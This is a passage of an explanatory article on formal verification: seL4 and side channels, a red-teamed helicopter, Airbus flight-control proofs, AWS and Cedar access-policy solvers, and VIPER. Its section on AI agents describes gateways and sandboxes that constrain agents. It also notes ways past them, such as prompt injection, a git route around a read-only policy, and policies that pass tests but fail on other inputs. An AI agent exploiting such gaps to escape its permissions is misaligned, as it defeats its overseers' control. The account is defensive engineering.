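More seriously, the confidentiality theorem relies on a hardware model that leaves out time. Processors keep recently used data in a cache for faster access. Suppose program T holds a secret, program S is designed to steal it, and the policy forbids communication between them. They take turns on the same processor core. To send a 1, T reads so much of its own memory that it pushes S's data out of the cache. To send a 0, it does nothing. S then times its own memory accesses, and slow ones mean 1. The programs haven't broken the policy, because they have done all this without accessing each other's memory.

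Spectre, an attack published in 2018, does not need T to cooperate. Processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. An attacker manipulates these predictions so that the victim program briefly reads a secret and uses it to choose the next memory address to read. The processor discards the results when the prediction turns out to be wrong, but a trace remains in the cache that the attacker can measure.

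These attacks reveal data without modifying any, so they don't contradict the proofs of functional correctness or integrity. But they mean that the confidentiality theorem rules out leaks only through the channels in the model. Heiser wrote on the seL4 mailing list (2020) that the developers had added a defence on x86 processors against Meltdown, a related attack, as soon as its discoverers announced it. But Heiser added that verification has to assume that the hardware behaves sanely.

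Heiser's group is working on a general remedy called time protection. The kernel gives each program its own share of a hardware resource or, where it cannot divide the resource, clears it before the next program runs. After clearing a resource, it waits until a fixed time so that the length of the clearing reveals nothing. According to Sison, tests showed that some x86 and Arm processors lacked the instructions to clear or disable certain components, so software could not close every channel. A research version of a RISC-V processor now has the missing instructions, and the group is working to prove that seL4 enforces time protection on such hardware.

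### The proofs completed in 2026

Each proof applies to particular versions of the kernel on particular processors. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains and extends the proofs, announced two major additions this year. The table combines them with the seL4 project's list from May.

| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | yes | yes | yes |
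| 64-bit RISC-V | yes | yes | yes |
| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | yes | yes | yes, since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality | yes, since June 2026 | not yet | not yet |
| 64-bit x86 | yes | not listed | not listed |

The August proof matters because 64-bit Arm processors are common. The June proof covers a version for machines, such as cars, that run safety-critical and less important tasks on the same processor. In Heiser's example, a control loop needs 20 milliseconds of processing every 100 milliseconds. If it always had priority, network packets could get lost while it ran. This version of seL4 can let the network driver interrupt the loop for at most 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves it enough time to meet its deadline. Heiser had expected the verification to take until 2027.

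In June Proofcraft also removed an obstacle to using the confidentiality theorem. Until then, developers had to set the time allotted to each group of programs before the system started and could not change it while the system ran. They can now prepare several timetables, such as one with long time slices for start-up and one with short slices for normal operation. A proof for several processor cores, each running its own copy of the kernel, is in progress.

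### The helicopter

The Unmanned Little Bird is a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. DARPA, the US military research agency, used it in HACMS, a programme to protect vehicles against cyberattack. In 2013 DARPA hired a red team of professional attackers to test the original helicopter. The team gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The software on the mission computer was originally one large application on Linux. Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages:

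1. They moved the whole application, with Linux, into a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on top of seL4. This alone made nothing safer.
2. They split it into several virtual machines, connected only by the channels they needed, and put the network software in a separate component.
3. They rewrote the ground communication, the encryption and the mission manager to run directly on seL4, in a language that rules out many kinds of crash. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine.
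4. They analysed what an attacker could achieve by taking over each component.

The last step showed that an attacker who controlled the network component could alter messages, but the encryption would expose the changes. An attacker who controlled the camera's virtual machine could only send false data to the mission manager, which checks what it receives.

The red team then received all the code and documentation, access to all external communication, and full administrator rights on the camera's virtual machine, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight, and the pilot never touched the controls.

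At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, DARPA invited hackers to take over a drone protected by seL4, and according to Heiser nobody succeeded. seL4 has been in mass-produced electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO since 2024, whereas the VAX security kernel's maker cancelled it before it went on sale.

The helicopter as a whole has no proof of safety. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the aircraft as informal. The theorems rule out escape from the camera's virtual machine by any attack that doesn't violate their assumptions, including attacks the red team never tried. They don't show that the mission manager would recognise all false camera data. The approach works best when separating components is enough to guarantee the desired property. It is less useful if connections change while the system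 runs, or if safety depends on the behaviour of many large components.

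## Flight-control software

seL4's theorems keep the parts of a system from interfering with one another, but they leave open whether each part does its own job. On a fly-by-wire airliner, one of the most critical parts is the flight-control software, which reads the pilot's controls and the aircraft's sensors and computes how far to move the rudder, elevators and other surfaces. A train can stop if its computer fails, but an aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so this software must keep running. Airbus has used formal methods on its aircraft software since 2001, and regulators accept some of the proofs in place of tests.

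### Certification under DO-178C

Manufacturers usually certify aircraft software under the standard DO-178, whose version B dates from 1992 and version C from December 2011. Engineers first write high-level requirements for the program, then low-level requirements for its individual functions, then the source code, which they compile into the executable code that runs on the aircraft. The standard sets objectives for each step. For example, the source code must comply with the low-level requirements. The US regulator FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) states that a manufacturer may show compliance with the safety regulations in another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it must meet every objective for the software's level of criticality.

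Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work, and that since version B came in, nobody had died because aircraft software failed to implement its requirements. Formal methods therefore had to compete with a process that already worked, and accident statistics cannot show whether they improved on it.

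For the most critical software, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code contains "if A or B", they need tests in which only A makes the difference and tests in which only B does. This measure of coverage exposes missing tests, missing requirements and code that no requirement calls for. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, replaces the measure with four activities:

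- Engineers prove every requirement and justify every assumption of the proof, such as the range of a sensor's values.
- They check that the requirements are complete, i.e. that they specify an output for all input conditions and the input conditions for every output.
- They show that no output depends on an input it should not depend on.
- They review the code for parts that correspond to no requirement, including parts that can never run.

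The proof tool also needs approval. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues (2009) explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that under DO-178B a company ran the tool on representative cases and checked the results, so confidence in the tool rested partly on tests. Tests on the real computer remain compulsory, and they also reveal faults in the hardware, which manufacturers often develop from scratch for a new aircraft.

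### Unit proofs with Caveat

Since 2002 Airbus has replaced some unit tests with unit proofs for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. Each unit proof covers a single function. An engineer writes the function's low-level requirements as a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. Once the function is written in C, a tool called Caveat tries to prove that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does.

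Suppose a function must limit a command x to at most 30 degrees. Its code is "if x > 30 then y = 30, else y = x", and the postcondition is y ≤ 30. Caveat works backwards from the postcondition to find what must hold before the code runs. In the first branch, y ≤ 30 becomes 30 ≤ 30, which is true. In the second, it becomes x ≤ 30, which holds because that branch runs only when x is not above 30. The postcondition therefore holds for every x. But a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy it, which is why DO-333 requires the set of requirements to be complete. Here the engineer would have to add that y equals x whenever x ≤ 30.

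Engineers had to guide many of these proofs by hand. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson, 2017) describes a collaboration with industry to automate nearly all of them in Caveat's successor, Frama-C.

Caveat examines each function separately and replaces any calls to other functions with stand-ins. It therefore misses errors caused by a programmer misunderstanding what a called function does. In 2009 Airbus was developing proofs for groups of functions, but Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a whole program met its requirements. In 2013 Airbus still wrote the high-level requirements informally and checked them by testing.

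Moy and Ledinot, writing with an Airbus engineer, report that unit proofs take less effort overall than unit tests, partly because they make maintenance easier. They give figures for Dassault but not for Airbus. Dassault tried formal checks of value ranges in the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. The checks took about a person-month to set up and saved about a person-month per release, so they saved effort overall only over several releases.

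### Tracking a variable as a range

Airbus also wanted to prove that whole programs are free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading past the end of an array, or computing a number too large to store. Nobody has to write a specification for this, because the rules of the C language already define most of these errors. For this, it used Astrée, a static analyser from the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Astrée uses abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact values of variables with a simpler description that is certain to include them, the simplest being a range.

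The following loop smooths the readings of a sensor:

```
x = 0
at every clock tick:
    read s            (between 0 and 100)
    x = 0.5 * x + s
```

The analyser has to show that x never becomes too large to store, however long the loop runs.

1. Before the loop, x lies in the range [0, 0].
2. After one pass x lies in [0, 100], after two in [0, 150], and after three in [0, 175]. In exact arithmetic, the upper limit creeps towards 200 without ever reaching it, so the analyser could go on like this for ever.
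3. To avoid this, it widens the range to the next value on a list of thresholds, say 1,000.
4. It checks whether the wider range is stable. If x is in [0, 1000], then 0.5x + s is in [0, 600], which lies inside [0, 1000].

The range [0, 1000] is therefore an invariant. It is wider than necessary, but it rules out overflow because the program can store numbers up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Suppose the loop also contains a counter n, which goes up by one whenever some event occurs. No threshold is stable, because n ≤ 1,000 before a pass guarantees only n ≤ 1,001 after it. The range grows until it exceeds the largest 32-bit integer, 2³¹ − 1, and the analyser reports a possible overflow. If the aircraft always lands before the counter reaches that value, this is a false alarm.

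Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003), in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, removed such alarms by relating counters to the clock. Such a counter goes up at most once per tick, and the user tells Astrée how many ticks a flight can last. In one Airbus program the limit was 3.6 million ticks, which kept n far below the 2.1 billion at which it would overflow.

### Why false alarms arise

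Because the ranges include every possible value, Astrée reports every possible run-time error if its assumptions about the inputs are right. But the ranges also include impossible values, often because a range doesn't record how variables are related. For example, if x lies in [0, 1], then 0.2x lies in [0, 0.2], and subtracting the second range from the first gives [−0.2, 1] for x − 0.2x. Astrée gets the true range, [0, 0.8], by first simplifying the expression to 0.8x.

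Digital filters, which are common in flight control, are harder to analyse. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* gives an example in which each output is 1.5 times the previous output, minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus some input terms. If the analyser records only that both earlier outputs lie between −M and M, it has to allow for a next output as large as 2.2M plus the input. The range more than doubles with each pass, until the analyser reports an overflow that can't happen.

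Blanchet and colleagues solved this with a different kind of description. Let X and Y be the last two outputs, and let the next output be aX − bY + t, where the input term t is never larger than t<sub>M</sub> in size. They showed that each pass preserves

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k

provided that 0 < b < 1, a² < 4b and k ≥ (t<sub>M</sub> / (1 − √b))². The points (X, Y) that satisfy this inequality fill an ellipse, and each pass maps the ellipse into itself. In the example, a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, so a² = 2.25 is less than 4b = 2.8. After allowing for rounding errors, Astrée proves that the output stays between −1327.05 and 1327.05.

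The Astrée team added ellipses, which a general-purpose analyser has little reason to include, because it was specialising the tool for one family of programs. It started with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so its alarms were presumably false. The team traced alarms to their causes and changed the analyser to remove them. One change often eliminated dozens or hundreds of alarms, because the same pattern recurred throughout the code. The number of alarms fell from 1,200 to 11. In November 2003, Astrée analysed the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, in 1 hour and 20 minutes and raised no alarms.

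Even a low rate of false alarms would have made the tool impractical. Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would leave several person-years of manual proof.

### From 467 alarms to none

Airbus engineers then had to show that they could use the tool themselves. In *Astrée*, Delmas and Souyris (2007) report analysing a control program of about 200,000 lines with more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours.

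| Stage | Alarms |
|---|---|
| First run | 467 |
| After widening ranges less often | 327 |
| After analysing an interpolation function case by case | 11 |
| End of the process | 0 |

Many of the first alarms came from a piece of code that the program used repeatedly. Astrée widened its ranges so often that the calculated output range was about 200 times the input range. The Airbus engineers extracted a small example, and in response the Astrée team added an option to widen less often.

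The interpolation function looked up values in a table and divided by the difference between two neighbouring entries. Neighbouring entries always differed, but Astrée had lost the information that these two were neighbours, so it reported a possible division by zero. The engineers added an instruction to analyse each position in the table separately.

One of the last 11 alarms was real. The program checked two hardware readings and then divided by their sum, but the hardware could change the readings between the check and the division.

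This tuning has to continue as the software changes. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program can make the analysis too imprecise again, and that the supplier may then have to adapt the tool. But Astrée scaled well, and by 2009 it could handle programs of 500,000 lines.

### The coding style

The programs were unusually easy to analyse because of how Airbus wrote them. Each is a single loop that reads its inputs, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. Control engineers draw most of the calculations as diagrams, and a generator turns the diagrams into C, so the same few patterns recur throughout the code.

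The programs never request memory while running, so the analyser can list all their variables in advance. No function calls itself, directly or through others, so the analyser can treat each call as a copy of the function's code. The engineers also specify the range of each hardware input. Together, these conditions nearly create a closed world for run-time errors.

A fixed schedule for the program's tasks helps with timing too. Airbus uses a tool called aiT to compute an upper limit on how long each task can take on a particular processor, and another called Stackanalyzer to compute an upper limit on the memory the task's function calls need.

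The French research agency ANR says that programs with concurrent tasks are much harder to analyse, and it describes a separate project to extend Astrée to them.

### CompCert and the Csmith test

Caveat and Astrée examine source code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's output. The seL4 team dealt with this problem by comparing the compiled kernel with its source. CompCert, a C compiler first released in 2008, has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program prescribes. The proof covers every program the compiler accepts, so nobody has to repeat it for each one, but it doesn't cover some of the first steps of compilation.

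Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including some in unverified parts of CompCert. But CompCert's development version was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, even after about six years of processor time.

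A verified compiler can also make software faster. Compilers normally optimise code, but optimised code is harder to trace back to its source, so developers of critical software often switch optimisation off. A user story from AbsInt, which sells the verified compiler CompCert, describes flight-control software of 125,000 lines, 92% of them generated. As the developers added functions, the unoptimised code came close to exceeding its time limits, so they turned to CompCert.

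Early in 2026 CompCert was approved for a computer on the ATR 42 and 72 regional aircraft, the first time a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler towards the objectives of DO-178C. According to Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)* (2026), proofs about the source code can now replace certain tests of the executable code. The CompCert project says the approval took a huge effort, even though the compiler's proof had existed for well over a decade.

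The rules have changed less than the tools. The FAA still listed its 2017 guidance as active in March 2026. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) reported that Airbus was revising all its design and verification processes for this software to make the most of formal techniques. Engineers would write each function's requirements in a formal language, and tools could then turn these into either a proof task or unit tests.

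### Whether the control laws suit the aircraft

None of these proofs shows that the aircraft will fly well. That depends on the control laws, the formulas that turn the pilot's commands and the sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. If a diagram had a plus sign where it needed a minus, the generator would reproduce the mistake in the code, and Astrée could still prove the program free of run-time errors. Blanchet and colleagues did not have access to the diagrams, because the rules required verification to be separate from design.

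Manufacturers test control laws with pilots and real hardware in the loop. Proving that a control law is safe would require a model of how the aircraft moves, and researchers have built such models for some collision-avoidance systems. Even with a model, someone would have to decide which behaviour is safe. Moy and Ledinot observe that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements, and that formal methods cannot establish whether the requirements capture what is needed for safety.

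Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them would not have prevented either crash.

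## Access policies for cloud accounts and AI agents

Airbus engineers may have to retune Astrée whenever they change a program. An access policy, which sets out who may do what with the data and computers in a cloud account, can change at any moment, so nobody could guide a new proof each time. Amazon still checks these policies by proof, using a program that translates each one into a formula and an SMT solver that checks the formula without human guidance. In 2026, Amazon and the chip maker NVIDIA were applying the same method to AI agents' permissions.

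### Policies as formulas

A policy in Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies certain users certain actions on certain resources, such as files. It may also set conditions, such as which network a request must come from. The system grants a request if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. A single "deny" can therefore override many "allows", so you can't tell what a policy permits by reading its statements one at a time.

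Amazon analyses these policies with a tool called Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the tool with two policies for the files of a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers.

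Let p be the person making a request, a the action and r the resource. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the policies become

X = (a = read ∧ p = student ∧ r = exam) ∨ (a = read ∧ p = assistant ∧ (r = exam ∨ r = answers))

Y = (a = read ∧ r is in the course folder) ∧ ¬(a = read ∧ p = student ∧ r = answers)

Each formula is true of exactly those requests that the policy allows.

### The containment query

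Suppose a lecturer wants to replace X with Y. The containment query asks whether the new policy allows any request that the old one refused. To answer it, the solver looks for values of p, a and r that make this formula true:

Y ∧ ¬X

One solution is p = visitor, a = read, r = answers. Y is true because the answers are in the course folder and the visitor is not a student. X is false because it covers only students and assistants. The new policy would let anyone who is not a student read the exam answers.

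| Request to read | Old policy (X) | New policy (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Student, exam | allowed | allowed |
| Student, answers | refused | refused |
| Student, class roster | refused | allowed |
| Visitor, answers | refused | allowed |

The opposite query, X ∧ ¬Y, has no solution, because Y allows all three kinds of request that make X true (a student reading the exam, and an assistant reading either file). The solver reports it as unsatisfiable, which proves that nobody loses access. Two policies are equivalent if neither query has a solution.

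Customers can write a security requirement as a policy too. If the university wants people to read course files only from its own network, it writes a policy B that allows reading only from that network and allows every other action from anywhere. A policy P meets the requirement if P ∧ ¬B has no solution.

The solver also finds mistakes that are hard to see. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that both appear to accept messages only from a source called "mytopic". The second uses an operator that means "if the request names a source, that source is mytopic". A request that names no source satisfies this condition, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

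### From thousands of checks to a billion

Policies may contain wildcards, where `*` stands for any run of characters. Wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Zelkova runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. In practice, it answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds.

The general-purpose solvers could not answer some questions that look easy. One was whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the first pattern is the second with an extra "b" after the "a", but neither Z3 nor another solver, CVC4, could work this out. Amazon extended Z3 with a method built for such patterns. In a million checks that had a solution, the extension was the fastest solver only 525 times, but in those cases the other two would often never have finished.

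In 2018 Amazon's services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Its use grew from a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years. An Amazon article, *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, reports that about a billion checks a day across AWS run on cvc5, the successor to CVC4. These figures all come from Amazon, and they don't measure how many mistakes the checks prevented.

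When the solvers run out of time, the analysis marks the data as public as a precaution. If the customer has chosen to block public access, the system then blocks access to the data, even for its intended users. This is safe but inconvenient. A customer whose smart lock depends on the data, for example, may not be able to get into the house. To avoid such timeouts, Amazon kept CVC4 when it added cvc5, which timed out on some problems that CVC4 could solve.

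Most customers would never write a specification like policy B. Amazon first offered ready-made ones, such as "no public access". It then built Access Analyzer, which treats the customer's account as trusted and lists who outside it can access what. The customer only has to decide whether each item is intended. Access Analyzer runs again whenever a policy changes, and each run takes a little computing time, whereas some changes to seL4 required months of proof work.

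### How Cedar keeps the questions decidable

Amazon built Zelkova for a policy language that already existed. It later designed a new language, Cedar, so that a solver could analyze its policies. Developers use Cedar to write access rules for their own applications, and they define the types of users, actions and resources. Like AWS policies, Cedar policies deny a request unless a rule permits it, and a rule that forbids the request overrides any that permit it.

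*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) shows that questions about Cedar rules, such as the containment query, are decidable, meaning that a procedure exists that always ends with the right answer. To make this possible, the language has no general loops, evaluating a rule changes nothing else, and a rule can multiply a number only by a constant. A checker called the validator ensures that every expression has a known type, such as text or a 64-bit integer, and each type has a counterpart in the solver.

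Groups were harder to handle. A Cedar rule can depend on whether a user belongs to a team, and teams can belong to other teams. A rule might apply only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. No real organisation has such a loop, so the rule never applies. But a solver without a constraint that excludes loops may treat one as possible and raise a false alarm.

Two axioms would rule out such loops: no team belongs to itself, and membership carries over from team to team. But stating them for all teams makes the problem undecidable, and the solver may run forever. Cutler and colleagues observed that a rule can only refer to the limited number of teams and users its expressions mention, so it is enough to state the axioms for those. In the example, the axioms become that A does not belong to itself, that B does not belong to itself, and that if A belongs to B, then A also belongs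 to everything B belongs to. A loop would put A inside itself, so the solver can no longer produce one.

The resulting translation is sound, meaning that if the solver finds no difference between two sets of rules, there is none. It is also complete, meaning that every difference the solver finds is real. Cutler and colleagues proved both properties on paper and were working on a machine-checked proof in 2024. On three example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

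The trade-off is a less expressive language. Rego, a popular alternative, lets developers define their own ways of combining rules, but it builds on Datalog, a language in which no procedure can always decide whether two programs are equivalent.

### A proved model and a tested program

Analyzing the rules is of little use if the program that applies them has bugs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that Amazon wrote this program twice. One version is a simple model in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs about them. The other, written in Rust, is the fast version that customers run.

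The team proved several properties of the model, including that a rule forbidding a request overrides any rule that permits it, that the order of the rules never matters, and that every evaluation finishes. The hardest proof showed that rules which pass the validator never cause a type error. This matters for security because Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, so a forbidding rule with a misspelled field name may forbid nothing unless the validator catches the mistake.

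The Rust version has no such proof. Every day Amazon runs millions of random rules and requests through both versions and compares the results. The team considered proving the Rust code directly, but found the available tools too limited. If it had written everything in Lean, it would have had few developers and libraries available.

Cedar's model had 1,673 lines, its proofs 5,714, and its Rust program 15,693. The proofs took about 3.4 lines for each line of model, whereas seL4's took 23 for each line of code. Attempting the proofs exposed four bugs, including one that would have made the validator run forever. Random testing found another 21, six of them in the parser, which has no model. Cedar's trusted base therefore includes the Rust program, and confidence in that program comes from tests.

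### Rules for an agent's tool calls

An AI agent can act on the world only through its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that security engineers should treat the language model as untrusted, because it makes mistakes and an attacker can plant instructions in the text it reads. In AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, every tool call must pass through a gateway, a small guard program that refuses calls that break Cedar rules. As with seL4, nobody has to predict what the untrusted part will attempt. Amazon made this checking generally available in March 2026.

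One rule allows bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited editions. Suppose an administrator adds a condition to the exception, so that it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This may look like a tighter rule. Let q be the quantity and L stand for "the order includes a limited edition":

Old = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L

New = q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)

New ∧ ¬Old simplifies to L ∧ 50 ≤ q ≤ 200. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition items was refused the discount under the old rule but would get it under the new one. Cedar's analysis tool reports the new rule as "more permissive", so the administrator can reconsider it before it takes effect.

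The guarantee covers only calls that go through the gateway. If the agent can also reach the shop's database by another route, the rules don't apply to calls made that way.

### Agents that ask for more permissions

Long-running agents often need access that nobody foresaw. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents, keeps each one in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, when OpenShell refuses an agent's network request, the agent can propose a narrow change to its policy, and a developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the change.

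With many agents, such reviews pile up, and people may start approving proposals without reading them. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) describes NVIDIA's response, a policy prover that builds on Amazon's earlier work and uses the Z3 solver. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the prover either shows that an agent's modelled permissions stay within a boundary or returns a concrete action that exceeds it.

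A simple comparison of new and old would not help here. The agent is asking for something the old policy refused, so "new and not old" always has a solution. *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a design experiment for OpenShell, instead compares the proposed policy with the most that the security team would ever accept:

there is an action x such that proposed(x) ∧ ¬maximum(x)

Here x consists of the program making the connection, the address and port it connects to, the network layer, the method (such as reading or writing) and the path. If no such x exists, the agent can have its new permission without exceeding the maximum.

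The developer zredlined (2026) built a different check into OpenShell's approval process. The prover looks for types of access that a reviewer should know about, such as a download program's new ability to change data on the code-sharing site GitHub. If a proposal adds no such access, OpenShell approves it in about a second. Otherwise, the proposal waits for a reviewer, who sees the evidence. An automatically approved proposal may still give the agent new access of a type that isn't on the prover's list.

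The prover's results also depend on its model of the network. Suppose a policy blocks every web request that would change data on GitHub, but lets the agent run git, the standard tool for exchanging code. Git has its own protocol, which the rules for web requests don't cover. If the agent's password permits writing, the agent can upload code despite its "read-only" policy. The prover can detect this only if its model includes git's protocol and what the password permits.

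Other companies are adopting these methods. In August 2026, Google released a proof tool, also based on Z3, for its own rule language. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that an AI agent may write a policy that passes the existing tests but fails on other inputs. In November, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) announced that NVIDIA was adopting Cedar, partly because comparisons between Cedar policies are decidable.

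### Permitted, intended and wise

All these proofs show what a set of rules permits. They don't show whether the owner meant to permit it, which is a particular concern if a language model wrote the rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that converts customers' plain-English rules to Cedar, then checks the result for signs of a mistake, such as a rule that never applies because it requires a customer to have gold and platinum status at once. AWS reports that these checks make the conversion significantly more accurate, but gives no figures. The checks would not catch a model writing a refund limit of $1,000 when the administrator asked for $100, because the rule would still be consistent and would still refuse some requests.

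A correct rule can also rely on false information. In AgentCore, a customer's status comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the model fills in the quantity ordered. If it enters 50 for a customer who wants 5, the call satisfies the rule for bulk discounts, and only a check in the shop's software could catch the error.

Finally, a policy can permit bad actions. A rule that allows refunds under $500 will allow a $499 refund to a customer who is owed nothing. Because the gateway checks each call separately, the rule also allows a hundred such refunds in a row. Limiting the total would require rules that cover whole sequences of tool calls.

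## Where formal assurance failed: VIPER, the VAX security kernel, WPA2 and distributed systems

Most of the systems described so far went into service, and the properties proved about them have held in use. Four other efforts fell short in different ways. Sellers of the VIPER microprocessor advertised a proof that nobody had finished. Digital Equipment Corporation cancelled its VAX security kernel before it went on sale. The Wi-Fi protocol WPA2 had a valid proof, but it left out the step that an attack later exploited. In three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, researchers found 16 bugs, most of them in the code around the proved parts.

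### VIPER's four levels

In the 1980s the British Ministry of Defence feared that computer errors had already caused deaths and would cause more. Its research station at Malvern, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), therefore designed VIPER, a microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants, and planned from the start to verify it formally. The designers kept it simple, with few registers and instructions, and made it halt on an illegal instruction, an unexpected overflow or a memory that didn't respond in time.

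RSRE described the processor at four levels and meant to connect them by proofs, so that the gates would provably carry out the instructions.

| Level | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Top | How each instruction changes the memory and the registers a programmer can see |
| Major state | The same change as a sequence of events, such as fetching the instruction and reading memory |
| Block | The main units, such as the instruction decoder and the arithmetic unit, and the data they exchange at each clock tick |
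| Gate | The logic gates in the manufacturers' designs |

One of the designers first proved by hand that the major-state level implements the top level. RSRE then hired Avra Cohn's group at Cambridge to repeat the proof with the HOL theorem prover. This exposed errors in the major-state description that invalidated the hand proof. For example, the description tested the previous instruction for legality instead of the one just fetched. With the errors corrected, the machine-checked proof took six months and over a million inference steps.

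That proof established less than its size suggests. Cohn explains in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* that both levels use the same expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof didn't require working out what the unit does. The proof would still have succeeded if the expression had described the wrong arithmetic.

### The missing links

The block level does describe the arithmetic, but RSRE supplied it partly as a diagram. Cohn had to turn the diagram into logic, sometimes guessing the connections from the names of the lines. The first attempt swapped two names, and the results derived from it looked plausible. Only an unsystematic inspection, rather late in the proof, revealed the mistake.

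From the corrected description, Cohn derived what the block model does for every instruction, which took several million steps. It remained to prove that these results match the top level. Addition shows what this involved. Let r and m be two 32-bit words, read as whole numbers, and let s and t be their leading bits. The top level first copies each word's leading bit into a 33rd place, which adds 2³²s to one number and 2³²t to the other. The sum is then

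(r + 2³²s) + (m + 2³²t) = r + m + 2³²(s + t)

The block level computes r + m. Both levels keep only the last 32 bits, discarding multiples of 2³², so they give the same answer.

This takes a few lines on paper, but HOL had no library of facts about bit strings, money was limited, and the correspondence was much less clear for some other operations. Cohn stopped there and gave the derived results to the designers, who inspected them and found no obvious errors.

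NASA commissioned a review of the whole effort, *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (Brock and Hunt, 1991), which found no formal proof between the block level and the gates. RSRE had compared these two levels by simulation, using a method called intelligent exhaustion. For an AND gate, for example, three tests cover all four input combinations, because if one input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is.

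The method is impractical for addition, because every bit can affect the final carry. Checking the carry of an n-bit adder takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² tests, or about 17 billion for 32 bits. RSRE therefore tested the arithmetic unit in 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole unit. Its roughly 6,000 test patterns uncovered design errors that conventional simulation would almost certainly have missed, but nobody proved that the patterns covered every case.

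Even a complete chain of proofs would not have covered some of the features that made VIPER attractive for safety-critical work. The top-level specification does not describe resets or the halt after a memory failure. It also does not define signed numbers, although the informal description requires the processor to stop when a signed addition overflows. A programmer could not have used the specification to prove that a program adds two integers correctly.

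Hunt had already verified a processor, the FM8501. The proof of its successor, the FM8502, used a single logic from the gates up to the instructions, so the kind of proof VIPER needed was possible. But Hunt was an experienced hardware designer and had designed the FM8501 to be verified, whereas Cohn had to verify somebody else's existing design.

### What VIPER's buyers were told

Manufacturers had built the chips and were advertising them before work on the block-level proof began. One promotional text promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it", and another stated that the gate-level design had been proved. Cohn replied that a physical chip cannot be the subject of a proof and that no formal proof existed at or near the gate level. She added that anyone calling a device "verified" should state the level of the models and the assumptions.

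The errors that Cohn found in the models never appeared in the chips, apparently because the manufacturers worked from different documents. This weakens the case for the proof, because if the chips can differ from the models, a correct model does not guarantee a correct chip.

VIPER's project leader, John Kershaw, responded in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's report. He accepted that nobody can strictly prove a physical device correct, but remained confident in VIPER because of informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips. In August 1989 RSRE had also checked the lower levels of a newer version with a better tool, and confirmed everything except some comparators that had too many inputs to analyse.

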